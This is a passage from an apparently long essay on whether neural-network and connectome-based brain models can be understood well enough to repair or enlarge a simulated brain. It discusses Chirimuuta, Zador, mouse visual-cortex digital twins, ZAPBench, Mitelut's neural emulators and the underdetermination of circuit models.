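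This is only partly encouraging for brain models. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law has this form, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. Nobody knows how much of the past a model of a given brain circuit needs. The neurons behind conditioned taste aversion, for instance, respond to events from several hours earlier. Vafa and colleagues also point out that being able to read information from a network does not show that the network uses it.

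The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, writing in The Transmitter, compares the orbit transformer to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe in the second century. In Ptolemy's system a planet moves around a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one. With two circles of radius R and s, turning at rates ω and Ω, one coordinate of the planet is

x(t) = R·cos(ωt) + s·cos(Ωt)

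Adding more circles lets an astronomer match almost any smooth, repeating path, including paths no planet would follow. A good match therefore does little to explain why planets move as they do. Astronomers still made useful predictions this way for more than a thousand years. Zador writes that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced the system, but this leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses had already made predictions much more accurate.

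Newton added the ability to answer questions about changes. For example, if the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's laws imply that the Earth would move into a tighter, elliptical orbit and that a year would last about 141 days. Neither Ptolemy's circles nor Kepler's original ellipses can be used to predict this, because the Sun's mass does not appear in them. Someone who wants to repair or enlarge a simulated brain also has questions about what a change would do.

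### Whether accuracy comes at the cost of understanding

The orbit experiment leaves open whether a model of a brain could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. Chirimuuta thinks that an important class of models could not be both. She borrows a test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. She applies the test to successive generations of models in two areas of neuroscience.

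One area is the motor cortex, where engineers use "decoders" to turn the activity of neurons into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A decoder from 1986, the population vector algorithm, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires most when the animal intends to move that way. The algorithm multiplies each neuron's preferred direction by its firing rate and adds up the results:

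movement = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₙpₙ

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 40 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the arm should move down and slightly to the left. This reasoning is easy to follow. The algorithm also assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. That assumption is false, but engineers used the algorithm successfully for nearly three decades.

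Later decoders added a running estimate of the arm's path, which smoothed out the noise but kept the simple relationship between firing and movement. Then a group at Stanford trained a recurrent network, one with feedback loops, to convert firing into movement. Users reached targets faster with it, and it was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But its builders could not say, even roughly, how a given neuron's firing affected the movement.

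Chirimuuta finds the same progression in vision. Early models treated a neuron in the retina or the visual cortex as adding up the light in one region and subtracting the light in another. They predicted responses to dots and bars well but responses to photographs badly. Neural networks have since predicted responses to natural scenes much better. One network trained only on flickering random dots even predicted responses to films of real scenes fairly well. As with the decoders, nobody can easily say what function it computes.

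She argues that the networks predict well and are hard to follow for the same reason, which is that they closely match a complicated function that real neurons compute. Even if interpretability researchers wrote out a network's equations in full, she thinks they would contain far too many terms for anyone to see what follows from them. The older models were easy to understand because they were simpler than the brain, and so partly false.

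Her claim covers models of what neurons compute, whose units are not meant to correspond to real neurons. She expects the same trade-off wherever scientists want to predict a complicated system outside controlled conditions, and a simulated brain seems to be such a system.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she conflates understanding a model with using a model to understand the brain. They accept that accurate models may be harder to understand. But scientists want to understand the brain, and they may learn more about it by partly understanding an accurate model than by fully understanding a poor one.

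Crook and Kästner give an example in which five factors determine some behaviour. Bob's model adds two quantities, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model has five quantities, one for each factor. She multiplies the first four by 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and adds the results, but always forgets the fifth. Suppose, for illustration, that the fifth should be multiplied by 0.1 and that every quantity equals 10. The right answer is then 27, but Alice gets 26 and Bob gets 20. They conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, although he understands his own model better than she understands hers.

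The example works, but it assumes that Alice's quantities correspond to the real factors. If they were like headaches in the L-DOPA trial, she would predict better than Bob and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed one of the factors. Researchers usually don't know whether the parts of a trained network correspond to anything in the brain.

To find out, Crook and Kästner propose that researchers train a network on a task that animals face, compare its behaviour with that of the animals, and use interpretability methods to work out how it does the task. The researchers would then turn the answer into a hypothesis about the brain and test it in a living animal. Crook and Kästner say that the interpretability step is the most uncertain. Their answer to Chirimuuta therefore depends on the success of interpretability research, which is doubtful according to the argument's last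 premise.

Crook and Kästner have the stronger argument where neuroscience is concerned, because neuroscientists can combine an accurate model with simpler models and experiments. But their distinction is less reassuring for someone who has to repair a simulated brain. That person has to understand the model itself, and they concede that accurate models may be hard to understand. A simple model like the population vector algorithm might help the repairer decide where to look, but it could not replace the simulated brain.

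### The link between a model and a brain

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a complex model is not its opacity but "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence that the model's workings correspond to those of the thing it models. Scientists with enough of this evidence could learn from a model they could not fully read, but reading a model without it would teach them only about the model.

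An experiment by the neuroscientists Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin, described in Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, supports the last point. They fitted flexible models to artificial data from a system whose internal dynamics they knew. Some of the models that predicted best were the furthest from the original system, and models could have features that the system lacked. Engel and Genkin could see these features well enough to tell that they were wrong, so opacity was not the problem. With recordings from a real brain, they would have had no known dynamics to compare the models with. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Neural networks, AI, and the goals of modeling*, similarly criticise researchers who treat the predictive power of deep networks as explanatory power.

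Sullivan's idea can be applied to a network that predicts the responses of a mouse's visual neurons. Suppose researchers discover that the network predicts one neuron's activity using a hidden unit that detects leftward movement. To learn whether the mouse does the same, they would have to find cells that detect leftward movement and connect to the neuron, silence them, and see whether the neuron's responses change as the network predicts. Until then, a different mechanism could fit the recordings equally well. Sullivan therefore seems to be right that the missing evidence matters a great deal for understanding the mouse, however well the researchers can read the network.

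Suppose researchers want to repair a network that wrongly predicts that the neuron ignores slow movement. They can use evidence about the mouse to detect the fault and determine the correct response, but not to identify which of the network's weights to change. For that, they must either interpret the network or find a repair method that works without interpreting it. Connectome-based models show even more clearly that matching a model to a brain and understanding how the model works are separate problems, since these models can be hard to follow even though the link from each unit to a neuron is well supported.

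Researchers enlarging a simulated brain would have no original to compare the added parts with, a difficulty that Sullivan's account does not address. They would have to infer how the added parts will behave from what they know about the old ones, which requires knowing which features of the old mechanism will stay the same in a bigger brain.

### Understanding as compression

So far, "understanding" has mostly meant being able to say what would happen if something changed. Zador's idea of it is more demanding. He thinks a good theory compresses many observations into something a person can hold and run in their head. His example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It has four variables, and a student can remember the gist: sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and the interplay produces the spike. The law for planets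 is similarly compact, at one line of algebra, whereas the neural network has 109 million parameters.

People must also be able to reason with a short description, as Nicod's axiom shows. Zador argues that such a description is useful well beyond the cases it came from. Newton's law covers falling apples and the tides as well as planets. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles helped to inspire the networks that now recognise images.

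*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) also connects understanding with compression, but applies the idea to the networks themselves. On Freeborn's account, a system understands something about its target, to some degree, if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Freeborn thinks deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. The orbit transformer is a plausible example. But the argument from opacity is about what people understand, and a network could meet Freeborn's standard even if nobody who works with it understands it.

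To repair or enlarge a simulated brain, people may not need to understand it in the way Zador understands the nerve impulse. Chirimuuta mentions neuroscientists who have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control. She rejects this definition, but that ability might be enough for repair. Zador suspects that the public would be satisfied with treatments that worked, even if no one understood why.

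An engineer can find out exactly what would happen to a simulated brain if one synapse were stronger by copying the simulation, strengthening the synapse and running the copy. This requires no theory, and neuroscientists studying a living animal have no comparable method.

The difficulty is choosing which changes to try. Suppose a fly model with 50 million synapses has a fault, and each change takes one minute to test. Testing every synapse once would take one computer about 95 years, or a thousand computers about five weeks. If the fault involves two synapses, there are about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ pairs to test, and the thousand computers would need more than two million years. An explanation greatly shortens the search. For example, someone who knows what h₂ does in the small network from the previous section will suspect it immediately if the network starts to output 2.

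Engineers can retrain a faulty neural network without knowing what is wrong with it, because backpropagation lets them adjust all the weights at once. They do need examples of correct behaviour, and the retraining may damage anything the examples leave out. Doboszewski and Elder discuss computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust an opaque method if it has a record of giving the right results under known conditions. For a repaired brain, recordings from the original could supply such a record. So repair may not require an explanation, at least for faults that show up in behaviour already recorded.

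Enlargement does not benefit in the same way. An engineer can see what an enlarged brain does only after building and running it, and the original brain provides no record of what the new abilities should look like. Tests could still show whether the old abilities had survived, and for a skill such as chess, anyone could check the results. It would be much harder to check whether a person's enlarged brain had kept their character in situations that the original never faced. An explanation that held for brains of different sizes would help here, as Newton's law of gravitation helped engineers send rockets to the Moon before anyone had been there.

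## Networks trained to predict brain activity

Researchers have trained neural networks to predict brain activity using recordings from mice, fish and people. These networks can be used to answer some questions about a brain very well, but some questions can't be answered this way at all. The networks' opacity would matter much less if accurate predictions were enough to repair or enlarge a simulated brain.

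### A model of the mouse visual cortex

Andreas Tolias's group has tested its digital twins in many ways. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice carried a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires. Each mouse watched videos on a monitor with its head fixed under a microscope, but it could run on a treadmill.

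Their network has four modules, which they trained together:

- The perspective module uses the tracked position of the eye to work out what the monitor looked like from where the mouse was.
- The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a summary of the mouse's behaviour and attention.
- The core takes in the output of both and produces 512 features of the scene at every location. It has feedback connections, so it can take earlier frames into account.
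- The readout picks one location in the scene for each neuron and adds up the features there, using weights specific to that neuron.

The prediction for neuron *n* at time *t* is therefore roughly

activity ≈ w₁·c₁(xₙ, yₙ, t) + w₂·c₂(xₙ, yₙ, t) + … + w₅₁₂·c₅₁₂(xₙ, yₙ, t)

where c₁ to c₅₁₂ are the core's features, (xₙ, yₙ) is the neuron's location in the scene, and w₁ to w₅₁₂ are its weights. Nearly everything the network has learned about vision is in the core, and all the neurons share it.

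To measure accuracy, the researchers correlated each neuron's predicted and recorded responses to new videos. A neuron never responds to the same video in quite the same way twice, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. They therefore used

score = correlation achieved ÷ correlation a perfect model would achieve

For example, if a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.6 for some neuron, a model that reaches 0.42 scores 0.7. On recordings from an earlier study, the network scored 25–46% higher than the best previous model.

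Next, they tested whether what the core had learned would carry over to other animals. They froze the core, which they had trained on about 66,000 neurons from the first eight mice, and fitted only the other three modules for each of four new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings per mouse, the median score passed 0.65 for all four. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to reach that score.

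The new mice also saw photographs, drifting patches of stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of randomly moving dots. Every part of the network had trained only on natural video. It still predicted the responses to drifting stripes with a median score above 0.55 after training on a new mouse's responses to only 16 minutes of video. This is a harder test than the one the orbit transformer passed, because that network only had to predict new solar systems of the kind it had trained on.

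Wang and colleagues then repeated some classic experiments on the model. In one, they measured which angle of edge each of about 30,000 neurons preferred, first in three mice and then in their digital twins. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the two measurements typically differed by 4°. So for this sort of question, a neuroscientist could experiment on the twin and use the time with the animal for other questions.

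### Anatomy that the network never saw

The group also built a digital twin of a mouse from the MICrONS project, which recorded the responses of more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, then sliced and imaged the same tissue to map its cells and synapses. The group trained the network only on the recordings. The trained network had 512 readout weights for each neuron, which Wang and colleagues call the neuron's "functional barcode". They then asked how much of the anatomy they could predict from these barcodes.

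A simple classifier using only the barcodes identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11 types of excitatory cell, which anatomists distinguish by shape, it was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. These cell types lie at different depths, and recordings get noisier with depth, so the classifier might have been detecting the noise. To check this, the researchers compared a classifier given only each neuron's depth with one given both the depth and the barcode, and the second did clearly better.

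In companion studies, the barcodes also predicted some features of the neurons' dendrites, and which neurons were connected by synapses, beyond what the neurons' proximity would predict.

This is impressive for a network that had no anatomical data. The classifiers did have such data, though, because they learned from labelled examples which barcodes go with which cell types. The result therefore shows that the barcodes contain information about anatomy, but not that the network uses anything like the mouse's wiring to make its predictions.

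The network's design prevents it from predicting what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron, however accurate its other predictions are. Its inputs are the video and the mouse's behaviour, its outputs are the neurons' responses, and no neuron in the model receives a signal from any other. Deleting a neuron from the digital twin would therefore leave the predictions for all the others unchanged, whereas in the mouse the neurons that it excites would probably fire less. The tests with new stimuli did not examine this kind of change, because they all altered what the mouse saw and left its brain intact.

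Wang and colleagues describe their model as just the beginning, since it covers only parts of the visual system in mice passively watching a screen. In a larger effort, *The Enigma Project* at Stanford, Tolias's team trains transformers with about a billion parameters on neural activity, visual input and behaviour together. Such a model might represent how neurons influence one another, but it could also represent one neuron as influencing another when both only receive the same input.

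### Forecasting a whole fish brain

A simulated brain has to keep running without new recordings of a real one, so it needs to predict future activity from past activity. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) set up a public test of this using the larval zebrafish, the only vertebrate in which researchers could record the whole brain at the level of single cells. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can capture neurons throughout its brain as they light up.

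The experimenters recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for two hours, imaging its whole brain about every 0.9 seconds. The fish's head was fixed, but it could move its tail in a virtual environment. In one of nine conditions, stripes drifted forward beneath the fish, and it tried to swim as if against a current. Electrodes picked up the signals to its tail, and a computer moved the stripes in response. The experimenters changed how far each stroke carried the fish, which made it adjust how hard it swam.

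A model in this test sees either 4 pictures (about four seconds) or 256 (about four minutes) and must predict the next 32, or roughly half a minute. Its score for each step ahead is the mean absolute error:

error = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity| over all neurons and starting times

The error depends on how active the brain is in each condition, so it is hard to interpret without a baseline. Lueckmann and colleagues used two baselines that involve no neural network. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts that each neuron will respond as it usually did to the stimulus the fish was about to see.

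Most of the trained models beat these baselines on average, but not always by much. With the short context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline when predicting half a minute ahead. A network with 18 million weights that worked directly on the video of the brain was best with the short context, especially at predicting the next frame. With the long context, most of the models were about equally good.

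One of these was Time-Mix, which predicts each neuron's future activity from that neuron's past activity alone. It forecast brain activity about as well as models that could combine information across the brain. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the other models are failing to use this information, and see this as an opportunity to build better ones. For now, though, a good score on this test is very weak evidence that a model has learned how the fish's neurons affect each other.

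Progress since then has mostly been in reducing the computing power that models need. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a program that writes and improves scientific software by trial and error. It produced a model that beat the published ones except at predicting one step ahead. *Aster* (2026) describes another such system, which worked on the one-step task. The best model designed by people took 36 hours to train on 16 high-end processors and had an error of 0.0182. In about two and a half days, the AI system produced a model with the same error that needed 190 times less computing power. Neither system had to discover anything about zebrafish, because its task was only to improve a score.

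Nobody knows how much lower the error could go. Some of a brain's activity is random, and some depends on things that the experimenters did not record or control, such as smells and the chemicals that change how neurons respond.

The error measure can also give a permanently silent neuron a better score than a realistic one. Suppose a neuron is active (1) a quarter of the time, at unpredictable moments, and silent (0) otherwise. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.25. A model that makes the neuron fire at random a quarter of the time is much more like the real neuron, but it disagrees with the recording 37.5% of the time, so its average error is 0.375. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures little about the distribution of activity, and they suggest adding other measures.

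This matters more when a model has to run on its own predictions. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) describes a model that does this, using a few seconds of activity at a time, without the simulated brain falling silent or becoming overactive. Its next-step error is below 0.02, but this can't be compared with the ZAPBench results because the recordings and the measure of activity are different.

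The ZAPBench video model also lacks much of what a simulated fish would need. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that it has no body or environment, and that it does not model how what the fish sees becomes neural activity or how neural activity becomes movement. A better test of such models may come from the same fish. After recording its brain activity, the researchers imaged its brain with an electron microscope, and they are now tracing its connectome so that they can check a model's predictions against the wiring of the brain it trained on.

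### Human choices and human brains

Networks can also be trained to predict behaviour instead of brain activity. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than most models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Critics then removed the task information from Centaur's input and found that it still scored well.

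This is possible because people's earlier choices often predict their later ones. Someone who has picked the left of two slot machines eight times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can learn this without representing that the machines pay out money. Such a model would make wrong predictions if players were instead told to lose as much as possible. Centaur may do more than this, but its high score doesn't prove that it does.

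The most ambitious plan for predicting human brain activity is the Stanford Digital Brain Project. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, published by The Transmitter on 2 November 2026, reports that the team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford has not disclosed how much. On 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026).

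Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced. They will do this in two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre but is slow, while a helmet of magnetic sensors is accurate to a millisecond but poor at locating activity. The researchers will train a model on both kinds of data, test its predictions under new conditions and on other groups' data, and compare it with simpler models.

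They hope the combination will give a model with higher resolution than either scanner, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". The institute rightly calls this a hypothesis. The MICrONS researchers reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Human cortex is less dense, but a scanner with millimetre resolution still averages over thousands of cells. If two neurons fire 10 and 30 times a second, their average is the same as if both fired 20 times. More measurements of the average will not distinguish these cases unless something else in the data does, such as timing or the person's behaviour.

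Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, told Chan that he would like to know how to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one: "Where do you perturb so that will happen?" Someone repairing a simulated brain would ask almost the same question. But the data the project has described come from people perceiving, remembering and speaking. Unless the team also records brains during treatments such as magnetic stimulation, it will have to assume that a model of undisturbed brains is also accurate for disturbed ones.

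Other groups are collecting similar data. Meta has trained a model called TRIBE v2 on brain scans of more than 700 volunteers, and says the model can predict the responses of people it has no data on. Meta also funds a separate "Digital Brain Project". The Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026), which coordinates the project, has selected nine research groups to receive $500,000 each to record brain activity.

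### The case that prediction is enough

Catalin Mitelut makes the strongest case that a predictive model could provide everything one wants from a simulated brain. In *A theory of neural emulators*, he uses "emulator" for a network that learns to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour together. Such a network is a trained brain model. It differs from an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense because its builders don't try to copy the brain's parts.

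Mitelut starts from what he takes to be the usual goal of computational neuroscience. Let x(t) be the state of the brain's components at time *t*, typically the firing of single neurons, and let s(t) be the stimuli. Neuroscientists want to find three functions:

x(t) = Q(x(t−1), s(t−1))
behaviour = F_b(x(t))
reportable conscious state = F_c(x(t))

*Q* says how the brain's state changes, and the other two say what it produces. Mitelut thinks researchers usually assume that they can write these functions down, that the functions describe mechanisms without which the behaviour couldn't occur, and that finding them takes data on single neurons or something smaller. He gives up all three assumptions. In place of x(t) he puts w(t), the activity of larger or smaller "parcels" of the brain, depending on the recording method:

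w(t) = R(w(t−1), s(t−1))
behaviour = E_b(w(t))
reportable conscious state = E_c(w(t))

Here *R*, E_b and E_c are neural networks fitted to data, and they need not resemble *Q*, F_b and F_c. Mitelut expects the predictions to improve with more data and smaller parcels. He argues that, in the limit, no test could distinguish the emulator's behaviour or conscious states from the animal's, even though nobody could explain either.

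He supports this mainly with the path-independence conjecture, which holds that behaviour and conscious states depend on which states the brain goes through, not on what caused those states. He cites awake brain surgery, in which electrical stimulation can produce emotions, images or even an urge to act. Researchers have also made mice behave as if they had seen something by using light to activate their visual neurons.

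He also offers a thought experiment. Imagine a circuit of two neurons that receives input from the rest of the brain. Cut the incoming connections and use electrodes to deliver exactly the same input. The neurons will fire as before, and nothing downstream will be different. Now extend this to more and more neurons. In the notation of causal models, if brain states S₁ and S₂ produce a conscious state C, and P₁ and P₂ normally cause S₁ and S₂, then

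C ⫫ (P₁, P₂) | (S₁, S₂)

which means that once S₁ and S₂ are fixed, P₁ and P₂ make no further difference to C.

The conjecture is plausible for two systems that actually go through the same states, and it would help anyone who only wants a copy. It is less helpful for repair. Suppose an injury destroys P₁. In the original brain, S₁ and C will both change. In the version with electrodes, neither changes, although the two systems were indistinguishable before the injury. So if Mitelut is right that the causal path makes no difference to behaviour, an engineer can't infer the path from behaviour, and a repair usually requires changing something along that path.

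Mitelut would probably answer that an emulator does learn the path. He writes that emulators implicitly capture a brain's causal pathways because they model its activity as well as its behaviour. They may capture some of these pathways, but the headache algorithm in the invented L-DOPA trial also fitted its data well and still failed under an intervention. Mitelut also appeals to the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the network will be right about situations unlike those in the data.

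How much data would an emulator take? Mitelut treats each measurement from each recording site as one "token", the unit in which engineers count the training data of language models. Fifteen rodents with 128 recording sites each, sampled 1,000 times a second for two years, would give

15 × 128 × 1,000 × 63,000,000 seconds ≈ 120 trillion tokens

He estimates that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was trained on about the same amount of data. A single rodent with 32 sites would provide roughly 80 billion tokens in a month.

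The comparison makes the brain recordings seem more informative than they are. The signal at a recording site is usually almost the same a thousandth of a second later, whereas the next word of a text is often new information. The recordings also come from 15 rodents, whose brains differ. If the rodents were mice, there would be one recording site for every 550,000 neurons. Mitelut himself says that whether practical emulators are possible is an empirical question.

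### What the recordings leave out

Some people who follow AI have proposed a human version of this idea, called "brain imitation learning". They would record a great deal of a person's brain activity and behaviour, and train a network to predict both from what came before. The network would then run on its own predictions, fed back in as input. Supporters note that training a network to imitate one that is already trained is usually easier than training it from scratch, and that a human brain is in a sense already trained.

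Steven Byrnes objects that such a network would not be an emulation of the person. He gives the made-up example of a kiss in the fourth grade. If nobody recorded the person's brain at the time, and they didn't recall the kiss during the later recording, the data will contain no trace of it. The memory is still in their synapses, but someone would have to examine them to find it. The language model trained on a diary has the same problem. Engineers trying to repair the simulation by comparing it with the recordings would not notice the missing memory, because the recordings lack it too.

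Byrnes's other objection is that the network might not reproduce a person's motives. What people want depends heavily on pain, hunger, hormones and the state of the blood vessels. Much of the processing of these signals happens in the brainstem, the spinal cord and deep regions of the cortex, which are hard to record from. The network would therefore be missing many of the inputs and outputs, and much of what happens in between. Byrnes concedes that it could learn to fill some of these gaps, as language models have learned a lot about people from text alone. But he thinks there would be much less reason to trust the network than to trust an emulation of a trustworthy person, which would have that person's motives. The network's motives in an unfamiliar situation would be partly guesswork.

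Better recording methods would shrink both gaps but are unlikely to close the memory gap, because a brain stores far more than it uses over a few years. A synapse scan might close that gap, though a model built from one would be at least partly connectome-based.

### Simple models that predicted badly

This does not mean that neuroscientists should return to simpler models. Critics who say that trained networks predict without explaining often compare them with models that are easy to understand. Defenders of prediction can reply that many of those simpler models, including the early models of visual neurons, poorly predicted responses to natural scenes and so explained less than they seemed to.

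Suppose an edge-detector model accounts for 30% of the repeatable variation in a neuron's responses to photographs. "This neuron detects edges" then explains at most 30% of what the neuron does when the animal looks at the world. Before accurate networks existed, researchers could easily blame the rest on noise. But if a network accounts for 70%, at least another 40% is a regular response to something in the pictures that the edge-detector model misses.

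The reply is strong but limited, because a model can predict badly when it is incomplete and still be right about the part it covers. Newton's law of gravity alone gives the wrong landing spot for a falling leaf because it leaves out air resistance, but the law is correct about gravity. A partial explanation might be very useful to someone repairing a simulated brain if the fault were in the part it explained. The reply does establish that critics of trained networks should hold simple models to the same tests.

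Accurate networks can also help researchers find explanations. In a procedure called an "inception loop", they use the network to find an image that should make a particular neuron fire strongly, then show it to the animal. If the neuron responds as predicted, they have learned something about it that they might never have thought to test.

Some accurate networks may be smaller than people expected. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes models with only two processing layers, tested on neurons from the primary visual cortex of mice and monkeys. The researchers recorded nearly 30,000 neurons in six mice looking at tens of thousands of natural images, and analysed the half that responded reliably. A two-layer model of one neuron is far easier to study than a shared core with feedback and 512 features, but it covers only that neuron's responses to pictures, in one of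 the parts of the brain that neuroscientists understand best.

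## Different mechanisms that give the same behaviour

A network can fit every recording of a brain and still work differently from that brain, because several mechanisms may produce the same recordings. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. It is the main reason a good fit may be of little use for repairing a simulated brain.

Two units are enough to produce the problem. Suppose that the output of a circuit is

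output = a × (signal of unit 1) + b × (signal of unit 2)

and that both units carry the same signal, x, at every moment of the recordings. The recorded output is x too. A modeller who fits a and b to these data will find that any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The table shows what three such models predict if someone interferes with unit 1.

| Weights (a, b) | Output in the recordings | Output if unit 1 is silent | Output if unit 1's signal doubles |
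|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x | 0 | 2x |
| (0, 1) | x | x | x |
| (0.5, 0.5) | x | 0.5x | 1.5x |

More recordings of the same kind would not help, because all three models would fit them too. The modeller needs recordings of moments when the two units carry different signals. If the living circuit never produces such moments, someone has to create them.

A clinician who wants to know whether boosting unit 1 would help a patient gets a different answer from each of the three simulations, and can't use the recordings to choose between them. This ambiguity matters less when the aim is only to restore recorded behaviour. For example, if a storage fault erased both weights, any pair adding up to 1 would restore the old output.

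### Half a million circuits with one rhythm

The best-known biological example is a small group of neurons that drives muscles in the stomachs of lobsters and other crustaceans. Three kinds of neuron fire in bursts, always in the same order, and neuroscientists know how they are connected. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must set its synapses' strengths and its neurons' electrical properties to produce this rhythm.

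Their model had three neurons, one for each kind, and seven synapses. They picked five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. They then simulated every combination:

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the roughly 20 million simulated circuits, or about a fifth. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In total, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the full set, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15 features, so matching the rhythm excluded most circuits but still left many different ones.

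The successful circuits differed widely. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength the researchers had tried, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. The seventh was nearly always weak in the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters. So fitting a model to behaviour can tightly constrain one part of a mechanism while leaving the part next to it almost unconstrained.

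It is less clear how much real lobsters differ from one another, and in *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulated circuits is a suitable way to find out. But even if every lobster had identical synapses, modellers could not work out their strengths from the rhythm alone. Prinz and colleagues suggest ruling out some of the simulated circuits by requiring that a circuit also respond correctly to the chemicals that modulate it in the animal.

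### What a connectome leaves open

Conversely, some simulated circuits with exactly the same synapse strengths behaved very differently because their neurons had different properties. This is a problem for anyone who builds a simulated brain from a connectome, which records the synapses but not those properties. A later study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, altered 100 sets of parameters that gave similar rhythms and found that the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves. In this circuit at least, a connectome omits the properties to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

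Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied pairs of artificial networks. One network, the "teacher", stands for a brain whose connectome is known. The other, the "student", has the same connections but starts with different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. When they trained the student to reproduce what the teacher does, it could often learn the task while its internal activity remained different. When they also trained it on the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to match too. Experimenters can also use their theory to help choose which neurons to record first.

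A chain of two neurons gives some idea of how a few recordings can do so much. Let the first neuron multiply its input by g₁ and the second multiply the result by g₂:

output = g₂ × g₁ × input

If two neurons in series each multiply their input by a fixed gain, and the final output is always six times the original input, the gains could be 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 1 and 6. Recording only the first neuron is enough to find both gains, because their product must be six.

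Recording doesn't help in the earlier example with weights a and b, because the modeller already knows the activity of both units. The ambiguity arises because the two signals always vary together, and only an intervention or a new situation that happens to separate them will resolve it. The result is also limited to students that obey the same equations as their teachers. A real brain might contain a process that the student's equations leave out, such as the molecular timers behind conditioned taste aversion, in which case no setting of the student's parameters would be right.

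### A fly brain with one free parameter

Two models of the fruit fly published in 2024 handle the missing properties in opposite ways. The Berkeley model, from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), treats all neurons as alike.

Each neuron has a voltage v that rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming spikes add to a synaptic input g, which pushes the voltage up or down and then fades:

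20 ms × dv/dt = (−52 − v) + g
5 ms × dg/dt = −g

If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and returns to rest. Each firing raises g in every neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the connection is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the connection is inhibitory. With these constants, roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software predicted each neuron's transmitter, which determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits others, from the electron microscope images. The other constants come from earlier experiments and models, except the 0.275 millivolts, the only free parameter. According to Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), who reuse the model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Shiu's team chose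 that value so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model has no hormones or electrical synapses, and its neurons do not fire until someone stimulates them.

The response to sugar is therefore a weak test by itself, but it does depend on the wiring. The motor neuron fired in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations in which the researchers had shuffled them.

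They also tested the model's predictions in live flies. In the largest test, they bred flies in which light would activate one chosen type of neuron, covering 106 types in the feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92 (87%). The ten correct positive predictions are better evidence for the model, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

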